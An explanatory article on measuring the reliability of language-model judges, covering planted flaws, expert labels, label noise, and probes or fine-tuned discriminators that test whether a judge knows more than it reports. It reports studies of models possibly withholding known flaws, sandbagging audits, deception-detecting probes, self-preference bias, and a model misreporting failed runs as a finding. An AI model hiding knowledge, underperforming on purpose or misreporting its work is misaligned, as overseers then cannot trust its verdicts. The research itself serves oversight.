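# Estimating the reliability of language model evaluators without human ground truth

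## The problem and the basic procedure

A language model evaluator, or judge, is a language model that grades another model's work. It receives a question, an answer and usually a rubric, and returns a verdict: correct or incorrect, a score, or a choice between two answers. Judges rank models on leaderboards, check code, screen for harmful content and supply the reward when developers train new models. They are cheaper and faster than human graders, but it is hard to measure how often they are right, especially on work that no person has graded.

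One way to estimate an evaluator's reliability is to gather difficult cases with known answers, train a classifier on them (usually from the same model), and test whether the classifier judges more accurately than the model does when simply prompted. If it does, the model's ordinary verdicts are probably less accurate than the model is capable of.

The question matters because people act on judges' verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluation pipelines treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking again with differently worded prompts. Training on a weak judge's grades can go wrong quickly. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories while the same model did the grading. The stories' scores from a much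 stronger model, which stood in for a human expert, rose at first and then fell within a few hundred training steps. At the peak, the improvement was 8% of what training on the stronger model's own grades could produce.

### Agreement with people

The usual way to test a judge is to have people grade the same answers and measure how closely their grades match the judge's. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges this way, using correlation and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites earlier work by Zheng in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat. It also cites a case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

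Even when agreement is very high, a statistical test on judge scores can too often report a difference between two systems when none exists. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that, on rating-scale data and for most agreement measures, the risk of such false alarms was still high at an agreement of 0.90 and returned to its normal level only above 0.99. This can happen because the few remaining disagreements may all favour the same system.

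Human raters also make mistakes, so measuring agreement with them can rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose the raters label 80% of answers correctly. A perfect judge will agree with them 80% of the time, while a judge that has learned to reproduce their mistakes will agree with them 100% of the time but be right on only 80% of answers.

Human raters miss flaws even in easy material. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries, a task of about ten minutes at most. People who could read a model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the extra flaws were nitpicks. But when the summaries were deliberately misleading, people with assistance also found the intended flaw 50% more often, so nitpicks don't explain the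 whole gain. A judge that caught the flaws unassisted raters missed would have received a lower score if it were graded on agreement with them. Saunders and colleagues expected human labels to become less reliable as tasks get harder.

Ye and Benton distinguish two ways that work can be beyond human checking. It may be too difficult for anyone to supervise, or models may produce it far faster than the few experts who could check it can read. Jan Leike, a co-author of the summaries study, gave an example of the first problem in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a backdoor in a model, and a reviewer who does not know this is possible will miss the flaw in the training code.

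Work at the research group Epoch AI shows why expert checking is slow. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the group's own work and held the results to the standard for employees. In one pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who read only the conclusions could easily have missed the mistake, because finding it requires checking the setup. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further test in which none of six models met the employee standard, so someone still has to find the faults in their work.

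Using a better model as the evaluator may not solve the problem. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more biased.

### The basic measures

"How often is the evaluator right?" can mean several things. If 90 of 100 answers are good and 10 are bad, the base rate, or share of good answers, is 90%. One evaluator approves all 100 answers. Another examines them but approves some bad answers and rejects some good ones.

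| | Approves everything | Examines the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers approved | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Bad answers rejected | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 100% | 90% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.85 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. By that measure the evaluator that approves everything wins, 90 to 89, without having caught a single bad answer. Sensitivity (the share of good answers judged good) and specificity (the share of bad answers judged bad) expose it at once. The three are linked:

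accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

So an evaluator's accuracy changes whenever the mix of good and bad answers changes, even if the evaluator stays the same. On 50 good and 50 bad answers of the same kinds, the evaluator that approves everything drops to 50% accuracy, and the other scores 85%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two rates and takes human verdicts as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues point out that a judge with perfect sensitivity and zero specificity will mark every answer correct, whatever the real share of correct answers. With good estimates of both rates, correction formulas can remove the bias from a reported pass rate.

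Real judges can come close to that extreme. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. Even the best judges, which recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback, caught fewer than 25% of the invalid feedback. A judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would score about 89% on the 100 answers in the table, the same as the evaluator that works. With equal numbers of valid and invalid answers, it would score about 60%.

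AUC, short for "area under the curve", applies to evaluators that give a score. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table has 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of a good and a bad answer. The evaluator that approves everything ties on all of them, so its AUC is 0.5. The other evaluator orders 648 pairs correctly, ties on 234 and gets 18 backwards, so its AUC is (648 + 234/2) / 900 = 0.85.

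With finer scores, AUC can show that a judge separates good answers from bad ones even when its verdicts don't. A judge that gives every good answer 0.9 and every bad answer 0.7, and approves anything above 0.5, has a specificity of zero and an AUC of 1. Its only fault is that its pass mark is too low, which is much easier to fix than being unable to tell good answers from bad.

### Two meanings of "without human ground truth"

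Ground truth is the correct label of a case, wherever the label comes from. "Without human ground truth" can mean that no person has judged the cases of interest, such as ten thousand pieces of code that a model wrote last night, or that the method uses no human labels at all. The second condition is much stronger, and most methods meet only the first.

Lee and colleagues need a set of human-labelled examples to estimate the judge's two error rates, after which the judge can grade any number of unlabelled answers. *Beyond Consensus* also relies on a small human-annotated set. Saunders and colleagues used human labels for their summaries, but for synthetic tasks such as adding two six-digit numbers they wrote programs to determine the right answers, so nobody had to grade each case. Planted flaws, which are errors someone puts into an answer on purpose, also provide a label without anyone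 grading the finished answer, though people still decide what counts as an error.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) comes closer to the strict meaning, because it estimates the reliability of each judge in a group from the judges' own comparisons, without labels. On a set of summaries, its estimates had a correlation of 72.2% with the judges' performance as measured against human judgements. The method can therefore run without human judgements, but its validation depended on them, and the same is likely to be true of any validated method of this kind.

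### The procedure in five steps

One method trains a classifier, called a trained discriminator. It starts from labelled hard cases, which evaluators often get wrong but whose correct labels the researchers know. Easy cases are of little use because if an evaluator gets them all right, there are no errors to measure. Each step of the method rests on an assumption.

1. Collect labelled hard cases, taking the labels from a program, a planted flaw, an expert or a later outcome. This assumes that the labels are correct.
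2. Train a discriminator on some of the cases, usually starting from the evaluator's own weights or internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it reads). This assumes that training brings out an ability the model already has, and neither teaches it a new one nor latches on to a surface cue such as length.
3. Ask the evaluator for its own judgement on the remaining cases, with no training on labelled cases of the task. This assumes that the request puts the same question that the labels answer, in a form to which the model responds as well as it ordinarily can.
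4. Compare the two on those held-out cases; the discriminator's accuracy minus the accuracy of the own judgement is the judgement gap. This assumes that there are enough held-out cases to tell a real difference from luck, and that none of them leaked into training.
5. Carry the result over to unlabelled cases. This assumes that the evaluator goes wrong there in the same ways, and at rates that the hard cases make it possible to work out.

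Saunders and colleagues introduced an early form of the comparison in 2022, setting a model's ability to discriminate against its ability to write criticisms.

Suppose a team collects 1,000 hard cases, half of which are good answers, then trains the discriminator on 600 and holds out the other 400. The discriminator classifies 312 of the 400 correctly (78%), while the evaluator's own judgement is correct on 248 (62%), so the judgement gap is 16 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent, the gap's standard error is about 3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 40 held-out cases, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

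Most of the difficulty is in the fifth step. The team cannot claim that its evaluator is 62% accurate on last night's code, because the test cases differ from ordinary work in two ways. The team chose hard cases that evaluators fail on, and ordinary work is presumably easier. It also made half the cases bad, and the proportion of bad cases in ordinary work may be very different. Both differences can be large, and the 400 held-out cases contain no information about either.

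### Reading the gap

A large gap suggests that the evaluator could judge better than it does. Leike took a large gap between discrimination and criticism to mean that models know of flaws "they aren't telling us when we ask nicely". On this reading, it would make sense to distrust the evaluator's verdicts and work on drawing out more of what it can detect.

That reading depends on the second assumption, and a large gap can have other causes. Saunders and colleagues noted that their discriminator might recognise a writer's style and mark down the summary because that writer's summaries tended to have more flaws. It would then score well without detecting the flaw in the summary itself. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a very large gap on a test where the more attractive answer is deliberately the worse one. The verdicts of 50 judges were right 45.6% of the time, while small classifiers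 reading the judges' activations were right 84.6% of the time. A rule that always picks the shorter answer reached 79.9% on the same test. The classifiers still found a signal after the researchers controlled for the surface features they had measured, so length does not explain the whole gap, but a rule that needs no understanding of the answers could account for most of it.

A small gap shows only that training found nothing more, but Leike was inclined to find it reassuring. His team had measured a gap he called surprisingly small, and had since struggled to find clean examples of models failing to report flaws they could detect. He argued that a discriminator trained on labelled examples should find any simple function of the activations that predicts the label, which would make it very difficult for a model to hide what it knows.

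The argument helps rule out hidden knowledge but not missing knowledge. If the discriminator scores 96% and the evaluator's own judgement scores 95%, the gap is one point and the evaluator is good, at least on those cases. If they score 56% and 55%, the gap is still one point, but the evaluator is barely better than chance on a balanced set of cases. Too few training cases or wrong labels can also shrink the gap by lowering the discriminator's accuracy. Because the gap does not measure accuracy, anyone who reports it should also include both accuracies.

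## Making hard cases whose answers are known

Labelled hard cases are difficult to find. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) asked for tasks that come from real work, are too hard for people to evaluate directly and still have a known answer. He pointed out that these requirements conflict, because there is usually no ground truth for a real task that people cannot evaluate. Researchers get round this by choosing tasks that a program can check, paying people who have more time or expertise than the evaluator's usual overseers, or introducing flaws into a real answer.

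### Labels from a program

A program can label an answer correct or incorrect if it has something to check the answer against, such as a test suite for code or an answer key for arithmetic. Once someone has written the checker, labelling each further answer takes almost no effort. But the label covers only what the checker examines. Code that passes its tests may still fail on an input the tests left out, and a maths solution may reach the right final number through bad reasoning.

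Finding cases that are hard to judge takes more work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of models that review code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) repeatedly sampled a model's solutions to difficult programming problems until they had pairs in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Reviewers had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder, and a critic model's comments did not help them significantly. The tests therefore provided correct labels for cases that people judged poorly even with a model's help.

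### Labels from people with more time or expertise

Sandwiching is an experimental design in which human experts supply the labels. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it, following a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who grade the results at the end. The same design works for testing an evaluator, because the experts' labels exist but neither the evaluator nor its overseers see them before the scoring.

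Bowman and colleagues used two existing sets of questions with known answers. One set, QuALITY, asks about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants got only five minutes. They answered 48.6% of the questions correctly alone and 76.8% with a chatbot's help. The published estimate for people without the time limit is 93.5%. Supplying these labels took more time but no special knowledge.

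The difficulty of a case also depends on who attempts it. One of the five participants on the QuALITY questions scored 89% unaided. Bowman and colleagues excluded that person from the results because the experimental design requires participants who do worse than the model.

An expert's label records what the expert believes after a careful look, and it takes the expert's time. Leike thought sandwiching was less general than planting flaws, because it works only where there are experts to trust.

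*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five expert-labelled datasets covering medicine, mathematics, science, code and the constructed language Lojban. Most of the flawed solutions come with a note of where the error is or what is wrong. Some of the errors are a model's own mistakes, and others were planted, either by experts or by a model with expert review.

Even with careful labelling, the experts marked only 222 of 319 medical solutions and 120 of 192 Lojban solutions as reliable enough to use. A single expert can also be a poor source of labels. The medical labels drew on several clinicians, and a lone clinician who tried the same test scored 0.55 on F1, while the best model scored 0.94. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of approved solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that are approved. If the labels had come from one clinician,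 the test could have penalized a good evaluator for disagreeing with a worse one.

Recchia and colleagues also asked models to say what the error was, which is a stricter test than asking whether there is one. On graduate-level science questions, the best F1 for telling correct from flawed solutions was 0.80, and the best model at naming errors identified the right one in 69% of the flawed solutions. GPT-4o did about as well as Claude Opus 4 at spotting flawed solutions but worse at naming the error. The hardest cases were arguments about code that reached the right verdict for a wrong reason. The best model found the mistake in 40% of them and human experts in 26%. The experts agreed so little with one another that the labels may be wrong.

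### Planting a flaw in a real answer

In his talk, Leike described a randomised test with "perturbed answers" and credited the idea to William Saunders. Someone takes a model's answer to a real question and makes it worse, which is usually much easier than making it better. The researchers then show an evaluator either the original or the altered version, chosen at random, and ask whether it contains the flaw. The evaluator sees only one version because seeing both would make the task too easy, and in real use there is no clean copy to compare with.

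Leike preferred to have AI systems write the flaws, so that the flaws would be subtle enough for people to miss. He said people could also write them if the researchers then threw out every flaw that human checkers found.

Saunders and colleagues had already run a version of this test in 2022 with their deliberately misleading summaries. The writer of each summary recorded the intended flaw. Other people then looked for flaws, each seeing one version of a summary, with or without a model's criticisms. Those without the criticisms found the intended flaw 27% of the time, and those with them found it 45% of the time, each with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

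The label means only that the altered answer is worse than the original in one known respect, not that the original is good. Saunders and colleagues had people look for faults in ordinary summaries written by a model. People working alone found something to criticise in 54% of the summaries, and people with assistance did so in 78%. Many of those faults may have been small, but a researcher who labels every unaltered answer "good" will count an evaluator as wrong whenever it correctly rejects one.

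McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code. They paid contractors to edit bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors could run a critic model on the altered code, and were told to make sure it missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, spent about fifty minutes reviewing each piece of code. They caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than the critic models did.

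In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used a model to plant flaws automatically. The model wrote up experiments from published machine learning papers as proposals, then planned and inserted a single methodological flaw in each, such as tuning a method on the data later used to test it. The proposals were about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. Other model calls checked that each edit changed the experiment itself and that a reader could detect the flaw without the paper. The researchers then removed pairs of original and flawed proposals that were easy for some models, leaving 1,858 pairs.

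Claude Opus 5 saw both designs in each pair and had to choose the sounder one. It picked the original in both orders of presentation on 77.9% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Ebadian and colleagues also had models score each design alone, which is closer to Leike's test and to real use. Opus 5 gave the original the higher score in 68.8% of a sample of 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model did 4 to 19 points worse when scoring designs alone than when comparing them.

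Researchers can also plant flaws without a language model. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, used a program to edit 720 maths solutions with correct final answers. They were auditing a metric that counts a solution only if a judge approves its reasoning, so they damaged the reasoning and the final answer separately. The table shows the share of solutions that each of three judges accepted.

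| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the reasoning, final answer correct | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Final answer wrong, reasoning unchanged | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer carried through the reasoning | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the reasoning had no measurable effect on any of the judges. The test's design may partly explain this, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on each changed number, and a lenient judge might treat the change as a slip. But that cannot explain why V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 accepted more solutions when the wrong answer ran through the reasoning than when it appeared only at the end. This suggests that these two judges mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. All three judges are open-weight models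 below the top tier, so stronger judges may behave differently.

The number of planted flaws per document matters too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses four copies of each paper, one clean and three with up to four errors each, because a single copy with twelve errors would be unlike most real papers. The clean copy shows how often a reviewer raises a false alarm.

Planted flaws can be too easy to find. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model looked for flaws in medical prediction models by querying them, and found the planted one in 69 of 72 runs. A simple script found it in all 24 flawed models. The three runs on each flawed model always agreed with each other, so the effective sample was 24 rather than 72.

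### Detecting the alteration instead of the flaw

An audience member at Leike's talk objected that altering an answer may change its statistics, and that a detector may pick up on this whether or not the alteration made the answer worse. Leike agreed that this was a real difficulty and said it was an open question how much it mattered in practice. He gave the example of an AI assistant that has a good sense of what an answer looks like after an AI has been asked to add a flaw to it.

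This problem raises the estimate of the judgement gap, because training rewards a discriminator for using traces of editing, while simply asking an evaluator to judge correctness does not particularly encourage it to use them.

Planted errors can carry crude traces of the editing. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) describes edits that replaced only part of a number and left expressions such as 5 × 10⁻¹² 10⁻⁶, which look wrong even to a reader who doesn't know the subject. Models can also imitate the style of planted material. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) inserted 450 errors into 150 academic papers, some of them absurd phrases unrelated to the text. When they asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors, it also reported some that appeared in none of the documents, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster".

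Filters remove the most obvious traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) accepts a planted wrong answer only if its length is within 15% of the original's, it contains no phrase such as "I made a mistake", and the final answer has changed. On a set of law school admission questions, 96.6% of the planted versions met the length condition, but only 54.6% did on a set of graduate science questions, because the model sometimes had to restructure a long derivation to fit the error in. So a length filter also favours errors that are easy to insert. Ebadian and colleagues had a model check for unnatural prose and other giveaways, but a model may miss traces that a trained discriminator can use.

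McAleese and colleagues trained discriminators to predict whether someone had tampered with code. Small models struggled, so the inserted bugs had no obvious giveaway. Larger models did better, but this doesn't show whether they were better at finding bugs or at recognising edits.

Harmless edits can help separate the effect of a planted flaw from the effect of editing itself. Suppose an evaluator rejects 10% of untouched answers, 30% of answers with a harmless edit and 80% of answers with a planted flaw. Of the 70-point difference between flawed and untouched answers, 20 points come from editing alone and 50 from the flaw. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) includes 60 harmless edits as controls. Its harmful edits change records of an AI agent's work in a medical database, for instance by substituting another patient's record number. Its harmless edits reorder the fields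 of a request or add a trailing zero to a number, and a program confirmed that all 60 were still correct.

Controls only work if the harmless edits resemble the harmful ones. A discriminator could easily distinguish a reordered field from a substituted record number without identifying which one endangers a patient. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) matches the edits more closely by rewriting scientific sentences in two ways, one that changes the claim and one that changes only the wording. People decide which direction each claim changed, because if a model did, the test would only measure agreement between two models.

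It also helps to ask the evaluator what the flaw is. Ebadian and colleagues looked at 8,781 cases in which a model had picked the sounder design in one order of presentation but not the other, and so might have been guessing. Another model compared the stated reasons with a description of the planted flaw and found an exact match in 85.5% of cases. However, this check suits evaluators that give reasons, and a trained discriminator usually returns only a score.

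Natural errors avoid the editing problem, but someone has to have found them. McAleese and colleagues had a second test set of bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself and human raters had noticed. These bugs were less severe than the inserted ones. They were also easier for people to catch, as expected, since people had already caught them. Ebadian and colleagues mention published papers as another source, with later errata or retractions supplying the labels.

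Skill with planted errors may not carry over to natural ones. One critic model that McAleese and colleagues trained mostly on inserted bugs learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) tested models separately on errors from an automatic injector and on errors that a trained model had made itself, cutting off the reasoning just after the first error and letting the model continue. Training on injected errors did not get models to correct themselves.

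The cleanest remedy is to draw right and wrong answers from the same source. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of programming solutions, one passing and one failing, that the same model wrote for the same problem and nobody edited. Logic puzzles and mazes allow this too. The wrong answers may still differ from the right ones in other ways, such as by being longer. The method also needs a program or an expert to identify the wrong answers, so it is least available for open-ended work, where labels are hardest to get.

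### How wrong labels change the gap

Suppose a fraction *h* of the labels are wrong, at random, and a classifier is truly right on a fraction *a* of the cases. With only two possible labels, the classifier matches the label when both are right and also when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)h = h + (1 − 2h)a

When the evaluator's measured accuracy is subtracted from the discriminator's, the first *h* cancels:

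measured gap = (1 − 2h) × true gap

Random label errors make classifiers that beat chance look less accurate than they are, and make the gap between them look smaller. With 10% of labels wrong, true accuracies of 0.90 and 0.80 appear as 0.82 and 0.74, so a 10-point gap appears as 8 points. Anyone who knows the error rate *h* can recover the true accuracy: (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.90.

Some labels are debatable rather than wrong. Ebadian and colleagues had people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, and estimated from this that 86% of the benchmark's pairs are valid. The reviewers often rejected a pair because the altered design was a legitimate alternative. If neither design is better in the remaining 14% of pairs, their labels are effectively random and half will count as wrong, which gives *h* = 0.07 and shrinks a gap by 14%.

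Choosing hard cases makes the problem worse, because a wrong label can make a case look hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 cases have wrong labels, and an evaluator is right 90% of the time on both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled cases. It makes 95 mistakes on the 950 correctly labelled cases. It is also right on 45 of the 50 mislabelled cases, but each of those looks like a mistake. A researcher who keeps the 140 apparent mistakes as hard cases gets a set in which 32% of the labels are wrong, up from 5%. The (1 − 2h) rule no longer holds for this set, because the evaluator got every mislabelled case in it right.

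*Tampered ML* shows the same pattern. Reviewers judged 93% of the pairs valid when at least two of three strong models had solved them, but only 66% when all three had failed. A label was also likely to be good if the reviewer preferred the original design before learning which one had the flaw. Reviewers later called 93% of these 123 pairs valid and none invalid. Keeping only those pairs would make the labels more reliable, but it would also remove flaws that the reviewers could not see for themselves.

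Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because a discriminator can learn them. For example, in a set of 1,000 cases, a labeller might wrongly mark 100 sound answers as flawed because they use an unfamiliar method. Suppose the evaluator is right 80% of the time on every kind of case. The discriminator is also right on 80% of the 900 correctly labelled cases, but it has learned the labeller's error and rejects all 100 mislabelled answers. Measured against the labels, the discriminator scores 82% and the evaluator 74%, although their true accuracies are 72% and 80%.

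| | Evaluator | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the label, 900 correctly labelled cases | 720 | 720 |
| Matches the label, 100 mislabelled cases | 20 | 100 |
| Measured accuracy | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| True accuracy | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The discriminator appears 8 points better but is really 8 points worse. The measured accuracies, 0.82 and 0.74, are the same ones that random errors produced above, where the discriminator was truly 10 points better, so the two scores alone are not enough to distinguish these situations.

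Having a second reviewer independently recheck some of the labels can help show whether the label errors are random or systematic. The reviewer should check cases where the discriminator matches the label and the evaluator does not, because these cases create the gap. If the discriminator and evaluator make mistakes about the true answers independently of each other, about 5% of these cases will have wrong labels in the random example and about 36% in the systematic one. A reviewer who rechecks 50 of them should therefore find two or three wrong labels in the random example and about 18 in the systematic one, provided that the reviewer does not share the first labeller's prejudice.

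## Training the discriminator and checking what it has learned

A team trains a classifier on some of the labelled hard cases and tests it on the rest. There are three common ways to build the classifier, and the same score means something different for each.

### Three designs

The most direct design is to fine-tune a copy of the evaluator as the discriminator. Researchers show the copy a question and an answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and adjust the weights to make the right reply, "yes" or "no", more probable. A variant called LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. Fine-tuning can draw on everything the network can compute, but it can also change what the network computes. A high score therefore shows that the model can judge such cases after this training, but not that it could before.

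A probe leaves the evaluator unchanged. The team runs each case through the model, saves the activations at one layer, often at the last word of the input, and fits a small classifier to them. The usual choice is logistic regression:

probability that the answer is good = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* holds one fitted weight for each of them, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu et al., 2025) adapted this to comparisons between two answers. Its method ends the prompt once with "Choice 1" as the better answer and once with "Choice 2", then fits the classifier to the difference between the two sets of activations. The subtraction cancels most of what the prompts share, such as the topic. Training a probe doesn't change the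 network, so it cannot give the network a new skill. A high score shows that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label.

The remaining design is to train a separate model, often a smaller one, on the text of the same cases. This may be the only option for a team that can use the evaluator only through its developer's interface. The separate model's score shows how much a model can learn about the labels from the text and the training cases. It is not evidence of what information the evaluator encodes, because the separate model has no access to the evaluator's weights or activations.

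That makes a separate model a useful baseline for the other two designs. In the earlier example, the discriminator was right on 78% of the held-out cases and the evaluator's own judgement on 62%. If a small separate model trained on the same 600 cases scored 77%, the discriminator could probably have learned nearly everything from those cases alone. The 16-point gap would then be weak evidence that the evaluator already had knowledge that its judgements didn't reflect.

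### Leike's argument, step by step

Leike's argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, that a model could hardly hide what it knows from a trained discriminator, needs four premises when written out in full:

1. If the model knows that an answer is flawed, its activations carry that knowledge as it processes the answer.
2. The activations carry the knowledge in a simple form.
3. Training on labelled cases finds the simple function of the activations that best predicts the label, and this function reflects the knowledge.
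4. The model cannot interfere with the training or behave differently once it is over.

One attraction of the argument is that a discriminator does not have to justify its answers. Leike imagined a model with a reliable "intuition" that some number is prime but no way to give evidence for it. That model could still answer yes or no. He thought that if such inexpressible knowledge were widespread, comparisons with a discriminator should reveal some of it.

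The first premise can fail when judging requires reasoning. An evaluator may find the error in a long calculation only by redoing the calculation in writing. If so, its activations on a first reading do not yet contain the verdict, and a probe fitted to them could do worse than the evaluator's judgement after reasoning, which would make the gap negative.

The word "simple" in the second premise is important. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input. Unless the probe's complexity is limited, the activations contain the verdict only in the trivial sense that the text does. Once it is limited, the argument depends on the model storing its knowledge in a form that the chosen classifier can use, which is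 not guaranteed.

Training can also fail to bring out knowledge that the network holds. Maiya and colleagues gave probes, LoRA and full fine-tuning the same 5,000 labels, and the probes did best at all three model sizes compared. The probes had the advantage of paired prompts, though, and the fine-tuned models saw each example only once. Maiya and colleagues expected fine-tuning to overtake probes with enough labels. Still, thousands of labels and full access to the weights did not bring out useful information that the network held, and in such cases the judgement gap is too small.

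The opposite error occurs when training teaches the model something new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and others, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on a single successful game of tic-tac-toe. In most cases, the model's results rose to nearly 100%. The computer opponent always made the same replies, so a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the example. The improvement therefore does not show that the models had been hiding skill at the game.

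Even when the network is frozen, the probe can still learn the raters' tastes, because it is trained on their labels. Maiya and colleagues also tried probes that used no labels, and found that labels helped more on subjective questions of text quality than on common-sense reasoning. They suggested that the labels helped the probe match the raters' tastes. If so, part of the labelled probe's advantage came from the raters rather than from the model's prior knowledge.

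Finally, the function that best predicts the label may have nothing to do with correctness. Length is also a simple function of the activations, and on the test of 50 judges described earlier, always choosing the shorter answer was right almost 80% of the time. The argument gives no reason to expect training to select knowledge over a cue that predicts the label equally well. Both such cues and new skills make the gap too large.

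### Controls

**Held-out groups.** If a team splits its cases at random, two answers to the same question, or the original and altered versions of one answer, can end up with one in the training set and the other in the test set. A discriminator can then score well by recognising the question. Keeping related cases in the same set prevents this. Holding out whole writers, kinds of flaw or datasets is a stricter test of whether what the discriminator has learned generalises.

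The choice of training data can greatly affect how often a discriminator wrongly flags honest replies. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, trained probes to recognise deceptive replies and set the threshold to catch 90% of them. Probes trained on data from the same task wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest replies for a Llama model and 1.9% for a Qwen model. Probes trained on other datasets wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama, and between 43% and 67% for Qwen.

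The source of the text also mattered. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a probe on other models' writing and applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model's own replies. At high detection rates, the probe flagged more than half of the truthful replies. A discriminator trained on answers with planted flaws could have the same problem with an evaluator's ordinary workload. Leike was wary of relying on generalisation for this reason. He wanted people to keep checking tasks drawn at random from the whole workload, so that a model would only have to generalise to other tasks from that workload.

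A model may have dozens of layers, and a probe can be trained on each. A team should choose the layer using only the training cases, for instance by repeatedly setting aside part of them, and use the held-out cases once, to test the chosen probe. Suppose the team instead tests 40 useless probes on 400 held-out cases and reports the best score. Each probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points. If their results were independent, the best would score about 55% on average. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the bias is smaller, but the best score is still too high on average.

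Fixing the layer in advance is simpler and often makes little difference to accuracy. In the models that Maiya and colleagues examined, the accuracy of supervised probes rose until 40–50% of the way through the network and then levelled off.

**Shuffled labels.** A team can randomly shuffle the labels across cases and repeat the entire procedure, including the choice of layer. With equal numbers of good and bad answers, accuracy on held-out cases should be about 50%. If it is consistently 55%, the procedure is using the test cases somewhere it shouldn't.

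Shuffling the labels within groups, such as each writer's answers, tests how well a discriminator can score by recognising the group alone. Suppose one writer's answers are good 80% of the time and another's 20% of the time, with equal numbers of each. A discriminator that only recognises the writer will score 80% by labelling all of the first writer's answers good and all of the second's bad. Shuffling the labels among each writer's own answers doesn't change those shares, so the discriminator can still reach 80%. If it scores 84% on the real labels, only the extra 4 points are evidence that it has learned more than who wrote each answer.

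*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this control to probes that predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning produce the right answer more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled labels among states at the same position and trained control probes in the same way as the real ones. All 50 real probes at the main layers outperformed their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another.

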